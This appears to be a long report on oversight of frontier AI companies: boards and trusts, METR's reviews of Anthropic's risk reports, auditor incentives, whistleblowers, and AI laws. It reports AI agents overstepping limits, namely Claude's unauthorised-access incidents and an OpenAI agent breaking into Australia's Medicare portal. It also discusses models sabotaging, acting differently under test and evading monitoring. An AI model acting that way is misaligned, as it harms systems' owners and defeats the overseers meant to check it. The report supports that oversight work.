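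Changing the arrangement takes substantial agreement among several parties, according to Stokel-Walker. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to agree most changes with either the board or the shareholders. It also described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies with a threshold of, for example, 75%, founders holding 50.1% of the votes would need only half of the remaining votes to rewrite the trust, and the other shareholders could not reach the threshold without them.

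#### Who decides on a release at Anthropic?

The prospectus Anthropic published for investors before its listing doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Frazier said he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. In 2024, Anthropic's voluntary safety policy partly addressed the question by giving the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". They had to share certain decisions with the directors and trustees before going ahead, but this didn't give the trustees a veto.

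If the trustees objected to a release four days away, they would first have to persuade the directors they had appointed. Those directors might disagree, and they don't have to follow the trustees' wishes. The trustees could replace them, but the new directors would then have to call a meeting, read the evidence and overrule the chief executive. This process might work in a dispute that lasts months, but it is poorly suited to stopping a release within days.

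### How the two bodies compare

OpenAI's committee has more power over releases than Anthropic's trust, because it can act on a single model without changing who runs the company. The committee is also probably more durable, because a public official can take OpenAI to court over the committee's powers, while the trust depends mainly on Anthropic's own corporate documents and the founders' continued support.

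Anthropic's trust looks more independent than OpenAI's committee. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, whereas most of the committee's members also help to run the business they are checking. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Both bodies are weakest in the information they receive. Kolter sees what the company's directors see, which is much more than an ethics board sees, but managers prepare most of it. The trustees have less direct access to evidence because they act mainly through directors, who also rely on managers.

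### What does a rarely used power show?

Two formal requests in about 20 months could mean that the committee is very effective or that it does very little. Suppose OpenAI developed eight risky models in that time. If managers expected hard questions, they might have fixed or dropped six of them before the review, leaving the committee only two to delay. If managers expected no trouble, they might have sent all eight unchanged, and the committee might have missed six and briefly delayed the other two. Outsiders would see two requests in both cases.

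The lack of pushback fits both cases too. Managers may accept a delay because they know the committee would win a fight, or because the delay doesn't hurt them. Kolter's testimony about the many extra requests for data is more useful, because an idle committee wouldn't make them. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra might also suggest that managers now stop models the committee would have stopped, but OpenAI had just had a humiliating security failure, which gave them plenty of other reasons.

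The committee probably does real work before major releases, but it hasn't shown that it can stop a model that Altman badly wants to launch. Having the legal right to stop one doesn't prove that it can. The board that fired him in 2023 had the legal right to do so, and he was reinstated within five days.

Anthropic's trust is even harder to assess. Its power to replace directors may make executives more careful even if the trustees never use it. Or executives may have concluded that the five outside trustees would never dare to use it. The first serious test would probably come during a crisis, and the trustees would never have removed a director before.

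It would be much easier to tell these explanations apart with a list of the models each body had reviewed, the changes it had asked for and the length of any delay. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include such details in the first of the annual public reports OpenAI had promised the attorneys general. The attorneys general could also ask for them directly. California's memorandum provides for quarterly meetings with senior people from the company and twice-yearly meetings with the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, but no meetings with the committee that can halt a release.

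## What can independent monitors see, and what have they found?

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust learn most of what they know from managers. An independent monitor could give them, and the public, a second source. Since October 2026, six people from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, have had company laptops and office space at Anthropic. METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it has found the company's reasoning much less convincing and has had to withhold much of the evidence.

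### Four kinds of check

An outsider can test a model, review a company's safety claims, check whether the company follows its own rules, or monitor it continuously. People often call all of these "audits", although they need very different access.

| Kind of check | What the outsider needs to see | Who usually pays | Who decides what to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test of a model | The model, ideally without the safeguards that customers get | The developer, a government or donors | Often the developer, which may have to approve the results |
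| Review of safety claims | Unredacted reports, the data behind them and the people who wrote them | Donors or the developer | The reviewer, unless the developer has kept a veto |
| Check against the company's own rules | Dated records of decisions, logs and private staff interviews | The company, which hires a law or auditing firm | The company |
| Standing monitor | All of the above, for as long as the work lasts | Donors, in METR's case | The monitor, apart from agreed redactions |

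Testing a model is the easiest kind of monitoring to arrange, but it shows the least about the company. METR has estimated the length of software tasks that many Claude models can complete, and METR (2026) used those estimates when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But a test can't show what access a company's staff give the model at work. The model may also behave better if it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes this possibility among the limitations of its own safety case.

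A reviewer of safety claims checks whether the evidence supports the company's argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see what had been redacted for other readers.

Checking whether a company follows its own rules takes less AI expertise and more persistence. Suppose a policy requires a safety test before staff may use a new model. The monitor needs to know when the test took place and when the first employee got access. The monitor also needs to talk privately with someone who might remember an exception, because managers can describe the policy honestly without knowing about one.

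All of these checks go out of date when a developer retrains its model. A standing monitor could learn of the change if someone mentions it or it appears in records the monitor can read.

### Why paying your own auditor biases the result

The best evidence on who should pay monitors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where polluting plants had to get an outside audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the customer, and one who always reported a pass could save money by hardly measuring anything.

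*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a different system. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants to follow new rules. These plants could no longer pick their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, and every auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a sample of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

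Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. They also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported much more truthfully at the plants with the new rules but kept giving false passes at the others. So the problem was mostly the incentive, and finding more honest auditors would not have solved it.

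The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between plants, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the lottery would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the central pool. The regulator could also punish plants for failing, and truthful reports might have changed much less without that threat.

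### Which of these problems do AI reviews share?

AI developers choose their reviewers, as the Gujarat plants did, which gives reviewers who want to be chosen again a reason to be lenient. No one routinely rechecks their reviews the way engineers repeated the measurements in Gujarat, so outsiders will probably not find out if a review is too generous.

Money is less of a problem at METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But companies do give it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which developers charge for using a model), and METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Access may matter more to METR than a fee would, because an evaluator that can't use the newest models soon has little to report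 about them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the condition on shares. Its operational independence is less clear because it does some of its engineering with donated tokens, though it could presumably buy tokens if it had to.

The field is also very small. METR, for example, began as a team at the research centre founded by Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's safety committee. People who know one another well can still criticise one another, as METR has done, but a lottery among evaluators would have few candidates.

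A lottery would have other drawbacks. It might take a team three months to learn how a developer trains its models, and a new draw each year would waste most of that work. Developers would also worry about an evaluator carrying secrets from one rival to the next. Repeat checking looks easier to copy. If a review rested on ten important claims, a second team could get the files for two of them, chosen after the first team had finished so that neither it nor the developer would know in advance which two.

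### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October. The section is about what could go wrong if a model with aims its developers didn't intend were given important work, especially inside Anthropic. It mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly, and that the misalignment it already knows about should cause little harm. It considers severe misalignment that it has failed to notice, and that affects everything a model does, "very unlikely". If the models did misbehave, Anthropic argues, monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe. It is less sure of this in the worst case, and rates catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely"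 to be mitigated.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They therefore had to take many of Anthropic's descriptions of its own systems on trust.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

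That conclusion is much less reassuring than "low risk" suggests. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, that gives no reassurance about a more capable successor, whereas good training would give some reason to hope that the next model will be safe too. And if the methods can't reliably detect a higher risk, Anthropic might also rate a more dangerous model as low risk.

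Some of the evidence behind this judgement is secret. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its internal report, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because they could help someone get past the monitoring. Still, the redactions made the company look safer, and the public knows this only because the reviewers mentioned it.

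Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and although the reviewers made small changes after its feedback, they changed none of their conclusions. This doesn't show how often companies use such vetoes, because outsiders might never hear about a review that a company blocked.

#### Did the reviews change anything?

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed the section on models automating AI research in Anthropic's February report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The criticism led Anthropic to revise its case. After discussions with the company, METR published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A better-argued report is easier for later reviewers to check, though it doesn't make the model safer.

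METR's work also led Anthropic to find another incident. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find the three cases of unauthorised access by Claude that it disclosed in July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Even a fairly unskilled monitor can prompt a company to look again by requesting records.

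### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR got far more access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, its researchers analysed internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation, and their best guess was that AI had caused much of the speedup.

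METR pointed out weaknesses in the estimate. Progress may have doubled only on tasks that a computer can grade, not on the messier work that makes up much of research. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR's researchers disagreed about some of this.

Outsiders can do little to settle these doubts. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

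Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since keeping this information from rivals is worth a lot of money.

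On the same day, METR published a second review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, in this case from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold at which Anthropic's policy treats automated research as a growing concern.

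This was partly a check of Anthropic against its own rules, and such checks can be weak. Applying the threshold requires judgement, so an outside reviewer and the company can read the same evidence differently. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, possibly for good technical reasons. But an AI developer can rewrite the safety policy it is checked against, which a factory in Gujarat couldn't do with the limit for particulates.

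Anthropic let METR publish these findings two weeks before the company listed its shares. The timing is some evidence that METR was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but that evidence is weakened because investors may have welcomed the finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before.

### Looking at several companies at once

A review of one developer can't show whether its rivals are better or worse. METR tried to address this with a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without their developers' permission or control. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

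METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A shared exercise puts some pressure on companies to take part, because a developer that refuses will stand out. But all four companies joined voluntarily and could decline to join the next one.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The most consequential outside review at a large technology company examined how a customer used its cloud service, rather than testing a model. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that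 the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm.

Microsoft had already conducted an internal review of the Israeli military's use of its products, with help from an outside firm. In May 2025 it reported that the review had found no evidence so far that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The August investigation found more, probably because journalists' reporting had shown where to look.

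Covington's investigators used only Microsoft's own business records, not the military's files, which Microsoft treats as the customer's private data. The records contained evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including the military's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the military's subscriptions.

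Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups considered this an important step and pressed Microsoft to go further. The company still sells software, cloud services and AI, including translation, to the Israeli military. According to press reports that Microsoft cites, the military apparently planned to move the recordings to a competitor's cloud. The people whose calls the unit had recorded may therefore have gained very little from Microsoft enforcing its own rule.

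Microsoft chose and paid the investigators, and they still reported a finding that lost it business. Three news organisations had already published the main allegation, with sources inside the project, so a false pass would have been risky for the law firm and its client. The Gujarat auditors did not face that risk, which may explain the different results. Investigators paid by the company they are examining may do good work on a widely watched scandal but much worse work on a routine check that nobody will read.

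The public also has to rely on the client's account. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* gives the main findings in a few paragraphs but doesn't include Covington's report. It then describes the changes Microsoft is making. For example, the company is revising how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and has opened a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology, anonymously if they wish.

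### Monitors with a desk at the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR's team would have access similar to what Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff have. The company had pledged stronger outside assessment the month before. It had also signed a White House accord in which developers including OpenAI, Google and Meta promised to work with independent evaluators.

METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish what it finds about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. These terms are much better than those of the October review.

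Other evaluators get less information. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review. Anthropic also plans an intermediate arrangement, in which an evaluator would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without permission.

Anthropic gave up this control only after some bargaining. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access.

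Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fairly describes the researchers' working arrangements, but not their authority. METR can publish a report but can't penalize Anthropic, whereas a bank inspector works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. The bank also can't ask for a different regulator.

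OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months to examine four claims. Two of these are that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, and that OpenAI would detect a model reasoning about doing so. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

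The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the deal falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI instead gives each team what OpenAI thinks a particular evaluation needs. That may be enough to check the four claims, but it makes Apollo less likely to discover by chance a problem nobody had thought to ask about, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

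### Could AI auditing become a profession?

These contracts all differ, and each took months of negotiation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits more like those of company accounts. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction.

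The proposal grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they can give. At the lowest level, which is about the best that current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the next level, the auditor sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the highest level, which nobody yet knows how to reach, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

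Several of their ideas would directly address the problems in Gujarat. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a time before moving to or from a developer. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", using government-approved standards, could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. An audit's findings would lapse automatically once the facts behind them changed.

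Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would do or promote this auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties well, but they also stand to benefit if the market for auditing grows.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to audit the most important risk, which is that people lose control of AI. Unlike accountants, who can compare a company's books with settled rules, AI auditors have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Developers also don't make standard claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. A model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass the test. Cotra thinks researchers will need to see the evidence and argue about it in public before there can be good standards.

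Brundage and colleagues in effect reply that publication alone isn't enough, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. METR's November study gives some support to both sides. Nobody outside Anthropic could have estimated the speed-up without confidential access, but because most of the best evidence is redacted, outside readers can't improve on METR's method or show that it is wrong.

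The disagreement matters less for simpler questions, such as whether a company tested a model before using it or whether managers overruled the safety team. An auditor can answer those without a science of misalignment. Auditors could start these checks now, and they might have caught some of the failures of 2026.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Answering questions like these depends on staff who are willing to talk. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had all worked closely with outsiders. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which METR published in late August. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Jasmine Wang had helped organise the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

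Korbak said he was called to a meeting with the head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then walked him out. He said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but didn't tell him what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

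Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang warned that staff would now expect to lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

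OpenAI says an investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for that. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and said they regretted losing colleagues whose work they had valued.

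The company didn't say what the further breach was. It prefers to keep employment matters private, which is normal and can protect both the employer and the people dismissed. But this leaves outsiders with only three detailed, signed accounts and a general accusation to compare. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. That isn't strong evidence, since none of them had seen the investigation.

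Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a rule on confidential information while trying to help an evaluator, and managers can enforce the rule more strictly against someone who has annoyed them. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and OpenAI signed an agreement with METR less than six weeks later.

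### Can monitors work if staff are afraid to talk to them?

Fear among the staff makes little difference to a test of a model, because the evaluator has the model and can run it. It could do serious damage to the other kinds of check, because a monitor with access to millions of records still has to know which ones to open. An engineer who tells the monitor to ask for the results from the second week of June can save a month of searching. The engineer can also say whether a gap in the records is a technical fault or something a manager chose not to write down.

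An engineer at OpenAI now has to guess where the limit is. Korbak had an official role in dealing with METR, and by his account that role neither protected him nor made clear what he had done wrong. Someone without such a role would be taking a larger risk. The cautious choice is to answer the evaluator's exact question, copy in a manager and volunteer nothing. This would involve no lying or rule-breaking, but the evaluator would learn little beyond what managers wanted to tell it.

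OpenAI's terms for Apollo could add to the problem. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This is sensible, because a researcher may be mistaken or passing on gossip. But to get confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, which may reveal who said it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

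Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is a better starting point, but managers could easily withdraw their encouragement, and no employee has yet publicly tested it by telling METR something very embarrassing.

A contract could protect staff more firmly by listing the subjects they may discuss with the monitor and stating that doing so isn't a breach of confidentiality, even if a manager would rather they stayed quiet. The list could leave out trade secrets that the monitor doesn't need. As with an employee director, the company could also need an outside arbitrator's approval to dismiss anyone in regular contact with the monitor. At OpenAI, an arbitrator could have examined the alleged breach without making it public, and the researchers' former colleagues would have had a better idea of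 what they could safely say to METR.

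## What can outside law do that a company's own bodies cannot?

A legislature can force an AI company to disclose information, penalise it and protect employees who speak up, all without the company's agreement. By contrast, a contract can protect an OpenAI researcher who talks to METR only if OpenAI agrees to sign it. A legislature can also apply the same rules to the company's competitors, and those rules stay in place when managers change their minds.

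By December 2026, laws on the most capable AI models were in force in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that would start to apply on 1 January 2027. None of the four requires employee directors or an ethics board. Only the Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying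 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and disclose how far it involved outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

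California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, an amount that a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 13 minutes. Lawmakers had considered a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill's amendments. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030.

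The company still decides what to promise in its framework. It has to describe its approach to outside evaluation, for example, but that approach could be to do very little. It could also weaken a promise later or drop it, as Google did with its weapons pledge, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while under the new one OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also largely leaves out models that only OpenAI's staff use. A narrow promise that the state can enforce may still be worth more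 than a broad, unenforceable one, but the public should know which document a company is quoting.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). A first violation will carry a penalty of up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, a tenth of what the earlier version allowed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. This may be the most useful difference from California, because the office could respond to a new kind of incident without waiting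 for another statute.

The Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must know frontier-model safety and have no financial conflict of interest, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", quoted in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). This objection is fair when auditors judge whether a model is safe, but less so when they check whether a company followed its own procedures. A more serious weakness is that each developer will hire its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

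California, by contrast, regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Two laws signed in September 2026 create a register of auditors and a higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Auditors may not review their own earlier work or hold interests likely to impair their objectivity. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as decisive, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). This gives developers a mild incentive to have their models audited.

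The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $40 billion in revenue, that would be $1.2 billion. The strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce severe risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If necessary, it can also make the developer restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and SB 53 contains no comparable power.

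A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They must also make a suitable body, such as a board committee or an independent council, responsible for overseeing severe risks. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring an ethics board, but a company can satisfy it with its existing directors.

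| Law | Starts to apply | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty | Independent audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Not required every year |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, but most duties in 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | Every year from 2028 |
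| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |

### Washington and the states

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and the Trump administration has tried to stop the states from filling the gap. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order alone can't repeal a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

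A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would subject the largest developers to audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day, but it would also block state laws on model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Illinois residents could benefit, because the federal audits would be more frequent than the state's, but they would be worse off if Congress removed the audits and kept the block on state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

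The federal government can act forcefully without a new law. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the controls at the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. An ethics board has no such power, but a government that can use it without clear rules might also use it against a company just because it dislikes the company.

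### Protection for whistleblowers

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws were little help to them because the dangers they feared weren't illegal yet. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI gave way after press coverage, without being legally compelled to.

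SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If the employee shows that reporting the danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps the employee because the company has most of the documents.

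But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns of a danger has to rely on the older laws. The protection also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not reports to journalists, an outside ethics board or METR. So this part of SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected Tomek Korbak's contact with METR.

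A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and former employees too. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

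### The Medicare breach

Disclosure can be slow when a company decides for itself what to report and when, as an incident in Australia shows. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

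The government was then slow to act too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the message, and the public learned of it on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had been validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

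The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But in June the government didn't know about the security hole, so it couldn't have known the impact was minor, and it couldn't fix the hole.

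OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and 54 of those days had passed by 12 August. A 72-hour deadline running from that date would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage a company from looking for breaches, so a good law would also require it to monitor its agents.

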